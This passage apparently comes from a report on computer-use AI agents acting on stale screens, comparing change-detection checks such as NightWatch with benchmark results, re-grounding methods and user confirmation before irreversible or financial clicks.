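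Jiang and colleagues propose a check that monitors the web page while the agent reasons. If it detects any relevant change to the page's structure, text or layout, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the period in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. However, the check could have the same weakness, because a page that updates constantly could trigger repeated alerts.

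NightWatch helps most clearly by preventing actions on changed targets. On DynaCU-Bench, switching off only the step that discards actions raised the share of changed targets from 3.6% to 15.9% and lowered success from 44.2% to 36.1%. Its 4.7-point lead over the agent with no check is less certain. When the researchers rebuilt the ordinary fixed wait in their own software, success was 33.3% instead of 39.5%, so differences of several points can come from chance or small details of the set-up. On OSWorld, NightWatch discarded only about three actions per 100 tasks and saved time mainly by waiting less.

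A reviewing model also has to be fast, because the screen keeps changing while it works. When the researchers replaced the small watcher with a 27-billion-parameter one, each call took 7.6 seconds and the success rate on DynaCU-Bench was only 32.7%.

None of these checks catches a wrong choice on a screen that hasn't changed. If the agent picks "Pay now" when the user asked for "Review details", the old and new screens match. Catching that error requires comparing the chosen element with the instruction again, as LookAgain does with its close-up or ReClick with its enlarged crops. These methods take longer, so a quick check for changes should come after them, immediately before the click.

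User confirmation can catch both kinds of error if the request shows which element the agent is about to click and what will happen. tianpan.co recommends asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible or financial and the agent isn't confident that its view of the screen is current. Asking interrupts the user and lengthens the delay between viewing the screen and clicking, since a person may take a minute to answer. The software needs to check the screen again after the user approves, or the approved click on "Confirm" could land on "Delete".
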